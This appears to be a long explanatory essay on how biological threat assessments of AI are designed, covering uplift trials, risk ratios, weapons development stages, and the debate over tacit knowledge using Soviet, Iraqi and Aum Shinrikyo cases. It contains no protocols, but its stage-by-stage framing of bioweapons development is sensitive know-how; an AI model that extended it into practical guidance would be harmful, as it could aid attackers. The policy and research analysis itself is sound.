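# Designing biological threat assessments of AI around the full weapons development process

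## What a biological threat assessment of AI tries to find out

A biological threat assessment of AI is a study of whether an AI system makes a biological attack more likely or more damaging. A biological attack is the deliberate release of a biological agent (a pathogen or toxin). Researchers published the first such studies in 2023, and the major AI companies now assess new models before releasing them.

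So far these studies have shown more about what the models know than about what difference that knowledge makes. In 2025 SecureBio, a non-profit research organisation, and the Center for AI Safety published the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures skill at working out why a laboratory procedure has failed. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, a summary of the results, reports that expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions from their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the experts in their own specialities. By November 2026 a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had reached about 61%, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* says that the company's Fable 5 model also outperforms experts on some highly complex biological tasks.

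Yet the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, describes substantial uncertainty about how such abilities affect risk in practice. Making a weapon takes materials, equipment and physical work as well as knowledge, and studies of whether AI helps people with all of that are hard to run. If a model scores almost three times as high as the specialists, an attack may have become much more likely, slightly more likely or hardly more likely at all, and the test result isn't enough to tell which.

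### Basic concepts

Two kinds of AI come up in these assessments. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn from large amounts of text and produce text in reply to questions. Biological tools are software, often AI models trained on biological data, that predicts or designs biological molecules or sequences. The best-known example is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

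*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways AI might contribute to an attack. A language model might help someone gather information and make a plan, or a biological tool might help someone design a more dangerous pathogen or toxin than they otherwise could. At the time, the second danger seemed largely confined to states and other sophisticated users, because the tools took considerable skill to operate.

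That is less safe to assume now that language models can work as agents, carrying out multi-step tasks using software or equipment. (An AI agent is unrelated to a biological agent.) Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, found in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* that such agents could manage initial interactions with biological tools, which could lower the expertise a user needs. According to the Frontier Model Forum's industry brief *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), agents may increasingly coordinate several tools across a whole project, from planning an experiment to running automated equipment.

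Each account that Peppin and colleagues examined is a threat model, which states who might cause harm, by what route, and where AI would help. Who the person is matters a great deal, and assessments usually distinguish novices, who have little or no laboratory experience, from experts, who have advanced training in biology. When OpenAI assessed its o1 models in 2024, it concluded that they could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat but could not enable non-experts to create one, since the models could not replace hands-on laboratory skill.

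Anthropic treats help for novices and help for experts as separate questions. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* ("CB" stands for chemical and biological) explains that the company already regards several of its Claude models as able to give significant help with known weapons to people with basic technical backgrounds. Its assessment of Mythos 5.1 therefore concentrated on whether the model could replace expert researchers or speed them up considerably. Specialists still disagree about which group AI mainly helps. Help for novices would increase the number of people who might attempt an attack, while experts already have some of the necessary skills.

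Uplift is how much better people do with an AI system than without it. Measuring it requires a baseline, which is whatever the comparison group may use, usually the internet without AI. In 2023, Soice and colleagues had small groups of students with no scientific training question chatbots about planning a biological attack, and concluded that language models would make pandemic-class pathogens widely accessible. But, as Peppin and colleagues point out, nobody compared the chatbots' help with what the students could have found online.

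A related term is marginal risk, the risk an AI system adds beyond that of tools already available. A model can add to this risk without providing new information if it finds the relevant page, explains it and answers follow-up questions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes novices getting and understanding information faster in this way. In January 2024 the US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology concluded that language models did not significantly increase the risk of a bioweapon, because they provided no information beyond what was already on the internet. The conclusion may have been right for the models of that time, but the lack of new information is a weak reason for it.

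The choice of baseline can also change the answer. A new model might add a lot compared with the internet alone but very little compared with last year's model. A long run of releases that each add very little could still produce a large change overall.

A capability evaluation tests what a model, or a person using it, can do, while a risk assessment is a judgement of how likely and how severe a harm is. Capability is only one input to that judgement, which also depends on how many people want to carry out an attack, what they can get hold of, and what stands in their way, including the model's own safeguards. SecureBio obtained its 61% from a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without the usual biological filters, and left out any question the model refused to answer. Those choices make sense for measuring capability, but they make the score a poor guide to the help an ordinary user would get.

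Evaluators may measure a capability well and still have no agreed way to interpret the result. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of a test of how much of a simulated laboratory project with harmless organisms the model could carry out by itself. OpenAI acknowledged that it did not yet have an "indicative threshold for what would constitute concerning uplift". Companies have to make decisions anyway. In 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than its earlier models. Testing had found no definitive evidence that the model had reached the company's threshold for those safeguards, but Anthropic could not rule it out and chose to be cautious.

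Evaluations also differ in where the work takes place. Wet-lab work uses real cells and equipment in a physical laboratory, while in silico work happens only on a computer. Every question-and-answer test is in silico, and so was RAND's test of agents using biological tools. Wet-lab studies come closer to real weapons development, but research on AI assistance with an actual biological weapon could break national security law or breach the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans such weapons. Researchers therefore often use proxy tasks, which are harmless procedures that resemble the dangerous ones in some respect, such as growing low-risk bacteria. How much they can learn from a proxy task depends on how closely it resembles the dangerous procedure.

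### From intention to weapon

The development process, which some specialists call the risk chain, is the sequence of stages from an actor's intention to the use of a biological weapon. There is no official list of the stages, but Peppin and colleagues quote one that Sandberg and Nelson published in 2020. In that list, a person first forms a malicious or misguided intention, which develops into a biological idea. The idea becomes biological data, such as the genome of a pathogen, and the data become a living thing. The person then has to culture and test it, and finally disperse it in the target environment.

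In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biological weapons programmes at George Mason University, divides the work differently, into selection of a biological agent, production, scale-up, stabilisation, testing, dissemination and weaponisation. The list reflects Ouagrham-Gormley's insistence that a biological agent is not yet a weapon, whether a human or an AI designed it. The agent has to survive further processing, and each stage requires different skills and brings new chances of contamination or failure.

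The two lists describe much the same process but divide different parts of it in detail. The first half of Sandberg and Nelson's chain needs no laboratory, because an intention, an idea and a genome file can exist in a head or on a computer. In Ouagrham-Gormley's list, only the choice of biological agent needs no laboratory, and culturing and testing, which Sandberg and Nelson cover in a few words, take up several stages. An assessor who counted the stages where a language model might help could get quite different impressions from the two lists.

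Some of the variation is legitimate, because the stages depend on the actor and the scenario. A state that wants a stockpile has to produce in quantity and keep the product usable in storage. A small group planning one attack faces those problems on a smaller scale, and a group that meant to use a pathogen found in nature would need little design work. Real planning also doesn't have to follow the order of the list. People may work on several stages at once, return to an earlier one after a failure, or start with whatever they have. Analysts use the sequence to check that they haven't missed anything.

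An assessor who has a list of tasks can mark where AI might help. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes a diagram that does this, adapted from work by Rose and Nelson, with separate labels for tasks where general-purpose AI could help and tasks where biological tools could. The labels show only where help is possible, so the assessor still has to find out how much AI helps. The conclusion may be about one task, one stage or the whole process, and this is the assessment's unit of analysis. Ouagrham-Gormley and other critics argue that it should be the whole process.

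### How to read the statistics

The strongest studies of uplift are randomised trials, like those used in medicine. Researchers randomly assign participants either to use the AI system or to join a comparison group. This makes the groups alike on average in skill, motivation and everything else, so any difference in their results comes from either the AI or luck. Researchers then use statistics to estimate how much of the difference luck could explain.

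Researchers often report the result of an uplift trial as a risk ratio, which is the share of people who succeed in one group divided by the share who succeed in the other. A ratio of 1 means that the groups did equally well. The word "risk" is used because in medicine the outcome is often an illness. In an uplift trial the outcome is usually completing a task, so the ratio does not measure the risk of an attack.

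Suppose 20 people attempt a task with AI and 20 without, and 6 succeed in the first group and 4 in the second. The success rates are 30% and 20%, so the risk ratio is 1.5. With so few people, a couple of lucky or unlucky participants could have produced the whole difference. Researchers express this uncertainty with a 95% confidence interval, a range of true values reasonably compatible with the data. The standard calculation gives a range of about 0.5 to 4.5, which means the AI could have halved people's chances of success or more than quadrupled them.

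Because the range includes 1, the difference is not statistically significant. By convention, researchers call a difference significant if chance would produce one at least as large less than one time in twenty when the AI has no effect. If each group had 200 people and the success rates stayed the same, the ratio would still be 1.5, but the range would shrink to about 1.1 to 2.1. The difference would then be significant because the trial was larger, not because the AI helped more.

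A finding of "no significant difference" therefore does not mean "no effect". Peppin and colleagues, reviewing the studies available in 2024, noted that those with an internet baseline had either found no statistically significant uplift or left the significance unclear. They inferred that the language models of the day did not meaningfully increase the risk of an attack compared with the internet. That inference goes further than the studies support. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the studies had small samples and possibly unrepresentative participants, and that better models quickly made the results out of date. A null result is informative only when the interval is narrow. If it ran from 0.9 to 1.1, a reader could reasonably rule out a large effect on that task with that model.

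Some studies instead report a credible interval, which comes from Bayesian statistics. The researchers start with a stated view of which effects are plausible, called a prior, and use the data to revise it. Given the prior and the data, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies inside a 95% credible interval. Most people wrongly interpret a confidence interval this way, but a 95% confidence level means that if researchers repeated the trial many times, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true value. The drawback of a credible interval is that it depends on the prior, which can sway the result considerably when the trial is small.

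A risk ratio is easier to interpret alongside the success rates behind it, because a rise from 1% to 2% and a rise from 40% to 80% both give a ratio of 2. On a task so hard that almost everybody fails, one extra success can double the ratio.

### Who makes the assessments

The companies that build the models do much of the work. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have a written framework that ties test results to decisions about safeguards. Government bodies also take part, including the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, as do research organisations and funders. Turner (2026), in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, lists twenty groups besides the leading AI companies, including SecureBio and RAND. Some organisations study the assessments themselves. For example, Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure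 the risk* covers the practices of eight companies.

Outside evaluators often work quickly and depend on the developer for access. SecureBio received GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, 2026, and delivered preliminary findings four days later. It delivered its final report on November 13, and OpenAI released the model on November 17. OpenAI offered advice on getting the best performance out of the model, but SecureBio kept control of its methods.

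Some of the evidence never becomes public. Governments often classify relevant data, especially on how states use AI, and developers hold back results that might help an attacker. OpenAI asked two leading experts in pandemic science to test whether a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards would produce dangerous ideas in response to open-ended questions. It published their overall conclusion that the model was weak at this but kept the specific findings confidential.

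## The argument for assessing the whole development process

Since the 1980s, analysts have expected one technology after another to "de-skill" biological weapons, so that untrained people could do what used to take experts. They expected it of DNA synthesis, synthetic biology and the gene-editing tool CRISPR, and many now expect it of AI. In a 2026 article in the *Georgetown Journal of International Affairs*, Ouagrham-Gormley argues that they keep making the same mistake of asking what a technology can do without asking what a weapons programme has to do.

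Unlike a gene-editing tool, a language model can try to explain to a beginner how to use it and suggest why an experiment failed, so AI might break the historical pattern. The case for assessing the whole process therefore has to rest on the argument itself rather than on history alone.

### The steps of the argument

Ouagrham-Gormley first objects that assessments tend to isolate one variable, usually access to written information, or one stage, usually the first, in which someone chooses or designs a biological agent. Evidence of this kind does reach policymakers. For example, the Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) cites controlled trials in which people with modest scientific backgrounds produced significantly stronger plans for acquiring biological weapons when they had a leading AI model. These trials had a comparison group, which Soice and colleagues'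 exercise with students lacked. But they measured the quality of plans, and a better plan may not lead to a weapon.

A series of stages separates a biological agent from a weapon. Someone who excels at one stage may be a beginner at the next, and a late mistake can ruin earlier work that went well. Even with the resources of a state, the American and Soviet programmes both at times ran into contamination they could not overcome or had an agent fail partway through the process.

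The last premise concerns integration, which means making the people, equipment and outputs of separate stages work together. An assessor could test every stage separately, find that AI helped with each, and still not know whether the results would fit together. A shortage of supplies or one missing skill can delay everything else. Ouagrham-Gormley counts management and organisation among a programme's needs because they affect whether its members learn from each other and from their failures.

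If all this is right, evidence that AI helps at one stage does not show that it helps overall. That conclusion is hard to dispute, but Ouagrham-Gormley also concludes that current assessments exaggerate the threat. Assessments that leave out the later stages could err in either direction, because they miss any help AI gives there as well as the obstacles. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that evaluations generally test one tool at a time, while a real project might involve several AI systems, and says it is unclear whether the results understate or overstate the risk. The claim that assessments exaggerate the threat depends on AI helping least at the stages they skip. Ouagrham-Gormley believes that it does, mainly because past programmes depended so heavily on hands-on knowledge.

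### Five questions about a new technology

*Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* sets out five questions for analysts to ask of any new technology:

1. Which stage of development does it make easier or faster?
2. Do its effects extend beyond that stage?
3. What complications might it introduce?
4. Does it require specialised expertise?
5. What might make that expertise hard to acquire and use?

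For AI, the first question is usually the easiest to answer. The trials the Atlantic Council cites concern planning, and the Virology Capabilities Test concerns laboratory troubleshooting.

It is much harder to find out whether the help extends any further. Peppin and colleagues give an example from ordinary drug research. AlphaFold greatly improved predictions of protein shapes, and researchers then used those predictions in docking software, which estimates how a potential drug will bind to a protein. Several studies found that the predicted shapes worked less well there than experimentally measured ones. Much of the improvement in predicting shapes didn't carry over to docking, even though both steps took place on a computer.

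The question about complications matters because AI can create work as well as save it. Ouagrham-Gormley refers to recent experiments in which AI-generated protocols and troubleshooting advice contained critical errors. A non-expert might not notice these errors, while an expert might notice them but would still have to check the advice in the laboratory, which uses up some of the time the AI saved.

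The expertise a user needs has changed quickly, now that AI agents can do some of the work of operating biological tools. Users may instead need to judge whether the output is any good, a skill that may be hard to learn in secret. According to Ouagrham-Gormley, most covert programmes start with little or no relevant expertise, and the way they organise to avoid detection also hinders learning.

The five questions don't include a method for combining the answers, which is an important gap. Ouagrham-Gormley gives no rule for deciding whether the overall risk has risen, or by how much, when a model helps a great deal with one stage, helps slightly with another, and introduces errors into a third. Two careful analysts could agree on all five answers and still disagree about whether to release the model.

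### Whole-chain risk analysis

Peppin and colleagues had taken a similar position in December 2024, though they reached it from research on AI rather than from the history of weapons programmes. They asked whether published studies justified the attention politicians and the press were giving to AI and biological risk.

Peppin and colleagues compared four studies of language models, all of which dealt with gathering information or planning. They knew of no empirical study of how getting information from a language model affected any later step. OpenAI, which ran one of the four studies with 100 participants, acknowledged the same limitation, writing that "information access alone is insufficient to create a biological threat". Peppin and colleagues found a similar gap in research on biological tools, where little was known about what happened after a design was produced on a computer.

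They also noticed that much of the evidence came from computer science, and that AI safety researchers and specialists in managing biological risks seldom cited each other. This may help explain why the studies stopped where they did, since computer scientists can test what a model knows without a laboratory.

The later steps require equipment, materials and training. Peppin and colleagues cited estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and access. If everyone else lacks things that AI can't provide, giving them better information changes little. But if AI can provide part of what they lack, the number could grow, and none of the four studies could have detected that.

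Peppin and colleagues made three recommendations. The first was "whole-chain risk analysis", which means studying how language models and biological tools affect the stages of developing and deploying a harmful biological substance. This analysis covers access to materials, specialised skills and laboratories as well as the models' biological capabilities. The second was to concentrate on models made for biology, or trained to do well at tasks in particular stages of the chain, instead of on all general-purpose models. The third was that policy should support more precise threat models and realistic, well-controlled studies to test them. They warned against requiring assessments that lacked a sound theory or a rigorous method.

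The advice to concentrate on specialised models is now the most outdated. It was reasonable in 2024, when researchers were still struggling to make general models outperform specialised ones. Since then, general-purpose models have outscored expert virologists on laboratory troubleshooting, and some can operate the specialised tools. An assessor who followed the advice closely could have overlooked these general-purpose models.

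The review's verdict on the models of its day is also out of date. Peppin and colleagues described harm from AI in biology as "a future risk rather than an immediate threat", but added that it would be irresponsible to dismiss the possibility. By February 2026 the evidence had changed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites controlled studies and new benchmarks which suggest that AI systems can help substantially more with weapons development than the internet alone, although larger studies are needed to confirm this. The case for whole-chain analysis doesn't depend on the old verdict and is, if anything, stronger now, because what happens after the planning stage matters more when the plans are better.

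### Assessments that already cover several stages

The criticism that assessments stop at the first stage is less accurate than it used to be. OpenAI divides the creation of a biological threat into ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which proposes common risk thresholds for AI companies, builds on this list. It treats AI's help as mainly informational during ideation and part of magnification. At the other stages, it treats the barriers as mainly physical or a matter of tacit knowledge, which is skill gained through practice that is hard or impossible to put into words.

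The first Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cited evaluations by Anthropic and OpenAI as evidence that the assistance general-purpose AI provides "varies across different stages of weapons development". This supports Ouagrham-Gormley's view that a result from one stage is a poor guide to the others. It also means that at least two developers were looking at more than one stage by 2025.

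But the number of stages in an assessment is a poor guide to how well it covers the process, because asking about a stage does not test whether someone can carry it out. An exam with questions on all five of OpenAI's stages would still measure only explicit knowledge, the kind that people can write down. Bengio and colleagues themselves cautioned that laboratory evaluations may not capture the full complexity of real weapons development.

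### When one stage matters most

Some stages stop more people than others, so AI help with the stage where people usually fail could matter a great deal even if AI is useless at every other stage. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) divides the process into six stages and similarly describes technical execution in the building stage as often the main barrier to success.

How much AI raises the chance of a successful attack can depend heavily on which stage it helps with. Suppose, for illustration, that an attack requires success at all five of its stages, and that a group has a 90% chance of getting through each of four stages but only a 10% chance of getting through the fifth. Its overall chance of success is the product of these, about 6.6%. If AI made one of the easy stages certain to succeed, the overall chance would rise to only 7.3%. If AI instead raised the chance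 at the hard stage from 10% to 50%, the overall chance would rise to about 33%. In this example, an assessor who studied only the hard stage would find most of the effect AI could have on the overall chance.

Now suppose that two of the five stages are hard, with a 10% chance of success at each. The group's overall chance starts at about 0.7%, and the same improvement at one hard stage raises it to about 3.6%. This is again a fivefold increase, but the overall chance remains low. In this simple calculation, an improvement at one stage always raises the overall chance in the same proportion (unless another stage is impossible), so an assessor needs to know about the other stages to tell whether the absolute increase is large or small.

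The calculation assumes that the stages are independent, but Ouagrham-Gormley's argument is largely that they aren't. If AI helps someone produce more at one stage but the next stage can't use the extra output, the improvement is lost. Her case is therefore strongest where integration is the main obstacle, and weakest where a group could manage everything except one isolated step.

AI may come to help with integration too. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) ranks risks by how capable and accessible a system is and how serious the consequences could be. It places agents that carry out laboratory work in the high-risk tier because of their autonomy, which matters more in this ranking than how sophisticated any single output is. An agent that kept track of a project from one stage to the next could do some of the coordinating that a team would otherwise do. Bengio and colleagues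 describe a related change in cloud laboratories, where researchers can run their experiments on automated equipment. This can cut some experiments from months to hours and may spread skills that used to be a barrier, though people are still essential for oversight and implementation.

Both developments make it riskier to assume that AI will help with separate tasks without also making it easier to connect them. Developing a weapon would still require materials, premises and people who can work together.

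### Whose process?

Ouagrham-Gormley takes much of her evidence from state programmes, and a small group planning a single attack might not need every stage that a state did. She answers that an individual or a small team is unlikely to have the full range of skills. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, use a case from outside biology to challenge the importance of hands-on knowledge. They describe a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. The comparison is imperfect, since an explosive is not a living thing that can die or become contaminated. Still, the case suggests that a difficult technical project does not always require an organisation.

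People also adapt their plans to their abilities. The Pandora Report summarises Chris Quillen's doctoral thesis on chemical and biological terrorism, in which he argues that the scientists in terrorist groups, rather than the leaders, decide what to pursue and how, based on what they know and what they believe they can achieve. If Quillen is right, AI could change which route a group attempts as well as how well it does. An assessor working from a fixed list of stages might therefore measure AI's help with a route that the group would never choose. Assessors can clearly define "the whole process" only after they specify who the actor is and what they are trying to do.

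Intention is part of the development process. Somebody has already decided to make a weapon before the first stage on Ouagrham-Gormley's list, the selection of a biological agent. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that the United States produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet biological attacks are extremely rare. The deadliest in modern US history, the 2001 anthrax letters, killed five people. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Transformer that having the skills "doesn't necessarily translate to wanting to use a bioweapon".

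These figures are more reassuring about biologists than about AI. Attacks may be rare because almost nobody wants to carry one out, or because the few people who do seldom have the training. If the second explanation is right, an AI system that made up for some of the missing training could meaningfully increase the risk of an attack. Testing a model's capabilities cannot show which explanation is right.

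### What a whole-process assessment could look like

Nobody can lawfully or safely run the whole process as an experiment, so assessors have to cover it by combining proxy tasks, historical cases and expert judgement. Separate studies will involve different people and probably different AI models. Researchers can combine the results in a risk model, but separate studies provide little evidence about integration, which Ouagrham-Gormley says assessments neglect.

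Anyone who requires evidence about the whole process before taking precautions might therefore never get it, however dangerous the models became. Brent and McKelvey worry about this kind of false reassurance. They argue that existing assessments underestimate the risk by assuming that weapons development depends on tacit knowledge, relying on imperfect benchmarks, and overlooking the help AI gives to people who already have skills. On their view, looking at more of the process could make the threat seem larger.

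Ouagrham-Gormley and Peppin and colleagues both ask for less than a full trial. Peppin and colleagues call for research on the link between access to information and the later steps, which is more manageable than studying the entire chain. Ouagrham-Gormley wants researchers to observe scientists who use AI in their own experiments, recording what they can do with it, what difficulties they run into and how they solve them. She suggests that the US National Academies of Sciences or the National Institutes of Health could work with these scientists. She also wants any regulation to wait for this kind of evidence, but waiting is harder to justify if the models improve faster than researchers can report their results.

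Observing scientists as they use AI in their work would avoid much of the artificiality of a test, because the work would be real and the results would matter to them. But they would also have training, colleagues, proper equipment and no need to hide. Researchers could therefore learn a good deal about what AI adds to competent laboratory work, but much less about what it adds for a beginner working alone, who is the person many of the warnings are about.

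## What past weapons programmes show about hands-on knowledge

Ouagrham-Gormley's view that AI helps least at the later stages is based on weapons programmes that ended before modern AI existed. In those programmes, trained people with detailed instructions often failed to make what the instructions described. Ouagrham-Gormley concludes that they lacked tacit knowledge, and doubts that a chatbot can supply it. Brent and McKelvey, along with several scientists at SecureBio, think a lack of tacit knowledge is a much weaker barrier than it looks.

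### How researchers study old programmes

Much of the evidence comes from interviews. In the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ouagrham-Gormley describes compiling an oral history of the American and Soviet programmes with Kathleen Vogel, another bioweapons researcher. They spoke to technicians, managers and administrators as well as scientists. Interviewees can explain what official records may leave out, such as who trained whom, which teams never spoke to each other and why a project fell behind.

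Former weapons scientists may judge a weapon easy or hard to make depending on how they are questioned. Soon after the anthrax letters of 2001, Ouagrham-Gormley asked a former Soviet weapons scientist whether terrorists could produce a weapon of that kind, and he replied that it would be easy. She then asked him to go through the process stage by stage. At each stage he thought of something else the terrorists would have to know or obtain, and by the end he had decided that it wasn't so simple. Former American weapons scientists changed their minds in the same way.

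This is decent evidence that even experts underestimate a long process when they think about it as a whole. But people will name obstacles when an interviewer asks for them, and a list of obstacles doesn't show how many a determined group could get around.

The evidence also comes from very few cases. Ouagrham-Gormley counts only the United States and the Soviet Union as having ever succeeded in developing biological weapons, and their success was limited. The known cases aren't a fair sample either, because researchers learn about programmes that governments admitted to, inspectors uncovered or police broke up. A competent group that stayed hidden would be missing. Bengio and colleagues noted in January 2025 that key evidence about malicious actors and their technical bottlenecks remains confidential.

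The cases are also old. The United States ended its programme in 1969, and the Soviet programme ended in the early 1990s. Scientists in these programmes could not ask a language model why an experiment had failed, so researchers can learn from the cases which obstacles existed, but not whether AI would remove them.

Vogel doubts that AI will do much to fill the gaps in what analysts know. In an article for Centrum Balticum, a Finnish think tank, she suggests that AI could search publications, purchasing records and satellite images for signs of a secret programme. But AI works with data that people can quantify or codify, which excludes the tacit knowledge used in weapons work, and it has limited ability to infer what a government or group intends. Vogel complains that most threat assessment focuses on the AI technology itself and neglects how people and machines could work together.

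### The Soviet factory that had the instructions

Ouagrham-Gormley's main example is a factory at Stepnogorsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan, that was supposed to produce an anthrax weapon designed by scientists at an institute in Russia. The designers sent a sample and about 400 pages of documents, but the factory's staff tried for two years and failed to produce the weapon.

Members of the original design team then came to work with the staff at the production site. Even with their help, production took another three years, and the resulting weapon differed from the original. Another Soviet weapon that was designed at one institute and produced at a separate site had similar problems.

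*Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* attributes the five years to two separate problems. The staff lacked knowledge that wasn't in the documents, and the visitors supplied it. Everyone then had to do a lot more experimenting to adapt the process to the factory's equipment, workforce and surroundings.

The staff had the documents, the sample and the resources of a state, so information alone was not enough. It is harder to say what an AI system would have changed. A model that could only repeat the documents would not have helped, but one that could suggest why a batch had failed might have shortened the three years of adaptation, or sent the staff after the wrong explanation. The factory was trying to meet a state's requirements for a weapon, so five years is a poor estimate of how long any other group would need.

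Two other groups in the interviews began with excellent civilian training. When the Soviet Union set up a new institute in the 1970s, it recruited leading virologists from a nearby university, who spent about five years learning weapons work with help from specialists at an older facility. The American programme had scientists from the best universities but no existing programme to learn from, and former members told Ouagrham-Gormley that it took them about two decades to feel they knew enough. These are people's own impressions, years later, of when they became competent, but they suggest that an expert in biology can be a beginner at making weapons.

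### Iraq and Aum Shinrikyo

Iraq's programme had trained scientists, but their specialities didn't match the work, and one was a cancer expert. The government also replaced competent people with loyal ones, because a defector could expose the secret programme. The same thing happened in South Africa, where a dentist loyal to the head of the programme ran one of its facilities for a time.

Secrecy also hinders learning. Managers divide the work so that few people know the whole plan, and a scientist who is stuck may not know that a colleague elsewhere has already solved the problem. Managers who know they lack the expertise for their job may add more secrecy to hide their failures.

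Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s. The cult had about $1 billion, according to Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge*, an essay for the Golden Gate Institute for AI. Members sprayed what they believed was a biological weapon from a rooftop in Tokyo, but nobody was harmed.

Accounts of the cult's expertise differ. Olvera describes a team of specialists that included doctors, engineers and microbiologists. Ouagrham-Gormley says the people working on biological weapons had no expertise in biology, apart from a leader whose training didn't fit the task. If Olvera is right, the cult's failure suggests that a general scientific education is not enough. But if the team were mostly beginners, as Ouagrham-Gormley says, their failure at a difficult task is unsurprising and is weak evidence of how a competent group would do.

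The podcast's interviewer worried that if these groups failed because they were badly run, the next one might have a better manager. Ouagrham-Gormley replied that secrecy pushes groups towards bad management because they have to put loyalty above competence. That is convincing for a programme with several departments, but less so for three friends who already trust each other and share everything they know.

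A reader who commented on Olvera's essay called Aum a case of "freakish incompetence" and pointed instead to the 1984 attack in Oregon by followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh. That attack made about 750 people ill and killed nobody. It was far from a weapon of mass destruction, but it shows that a group can do harm without anything like a state programme. Historians who study only attempts at large-scale weapons will find a higher proportion of failures than those who count every deliberate use of a pathogen.

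### Personal, communal and organisational knowledge

Ouagrham-Gormley distinguishes several kinds of tacit knowledge. One is personal knowledge, the skill an individual builds up over years of practice. Experts can't write some of it down because they don't know they have it. A colleague acquires it by working next to the expert, often without either of them noticing. In the podcast, Ouagrham-Gormley cites research suggesting that this takes several months to a year.

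The members of a team create communal knowledge by working together, and none of them has all of it. If the team breaks up, the members keep their own skills, but the communal knowledge tends to disappear.

The difference between personal and communal knowledge had practical consequences. After the Soviet Union collapsed, foreign governments paid former weapons scientists to stay at their old institutes so that they wouldn't take their skills to countries such as Iran or North Korea. Ouagrham-Gormley thought this was sensible at the time, but later concluded that at institutes where most of the knowledge was communal, the payments were keeping together the teams that could rebuild a weapon.

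The secret programmes in Iraq and South Africa were worst at building organisational knowledge, which consists of the habits, ways of reasoning and working arrangements that help people learn from each other. An AI system that taught each member of such a programme well might still not get them to share what they had learned.

An example from physics shows why written instructions may not be enough. Nature's *A little knowledge* (2014) recounts that Russian physicists reported measurements of sapphire quality so precise that Western researchers thought them impossible. Laboratories in the United States and Britain couldn't reproduce them, and mistrust grew. In Ouagrham-Gormley's telling, a Russian physicist then visited a British laboratory and showed how he did it. The procedure involved hanging the sapphire from a greased thread, and the Russians used oil from their own skin while others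 used animal grease.

Both sides of the debate over AI could use this story. The trick can be explained in one sentence, so a chatbot could pass it on as easily as a visitor could. But the British physicists needed about a year of practice after they had seen it done. Ouagrham-Gormley thinks the demonstration also helped them persist, because people put up with more failures when they have seen that a result is possible.

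Even careful authors leave things out of written procedures. A procedure rarely explains the reason for each decision, which makes it hard to adapt, and it describes what worked with one laboratory's equipment and conditions. A language model trained on such documents might have the same gaps, though it can also draw on many accounts of the same problem. The interviewer suggested that online laboratory notebooks, where scientists record their daily work, might contain more of the missing detail than published papers. Ouagrham-Gormley was more concerned about the quality of the data and whether users could tell good answers from invented ones.

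### The case against the barrier

Brent and McKelvey first define tacit knowledge more narrowly. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a commentary on their work, they mean knowledge relevant to a technical project that people can't easily put into words. Once someone puts it into words, it is no longer tacit. They then split the supposed barrier into separate abilities and ask whether a language model could give useful guidance on each.

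The main historical case is Anders Breivik, a Norwegian ultranationalist who built a bomb in 2011. He had no real scientific training, worked alone and learned from material he found online. His case covers the whole development process, from idea to working device, rather than a single task. His notes describe choosing between alternatives, dealing with practical constraints and repeatedly working out what had gone wrong. On the usual account of tacit knowledge, he should have needed a teacher for much of this.

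Brent and McKelvey argue that what Breivik did was more complex than the laboratory techniques used with animal viruses. They also review earlier efforts to document how scientists construct pathogens, and treat them as evidence that text can convey this kind of work. From these examples they list what a technical project needs to succeed, then use the list to assess the guidance that three AI models from 2024 gave on a test case. They judge the guidance accurate and conclude that the models could already help a motivated user develop a weapon.

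Brent and McKelvey want AI companies to build new tests around such a list. In an earlier, June 2025 version of the paper, they acknowledged that it might already be too late for better tests to make a meaningful difference.

Nobody followed the models' guidance in a laboratory, which is a weakness because the staff at Stepnogorsk apparently had accurate instructions and still failed. Breivik is also a single case, chosen because he succeeded, and nobody knows how many people tried something similar and gave up. Ouagrham-Gormley's cases have the opposite problem, since most are failures.

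Some of the disagreement is about what "tacit knowledge" means. Ouagrham-Gormley objects to treating it as a collection of laboratory tips that people could write down with better tools. She accepts that some of it consists of such tips, but says that the personal, communal and organisational kinds can't be reduced to them. Brent and McKelvey may be right about how much people can write down, and Ouagrham-Gormley may also be right that what remains is enough to make most attempts fail.

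In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, an October 2026 essay from SecureBio, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak accept that some expertise takes years to acquire, but complain that people use “tacit knowledge” for everything from handling basic equipment to diagnosing a failure nobody has seen before. They prefer to rank skills by how hard they are to learn. They estimate that a beginner can pick up basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it. They put learning to carry out a procedure reliably and recognise common failures at weeks to months, adapting a procedure to local conditions at months to years, and diagnosing unfamiliar failures at years.

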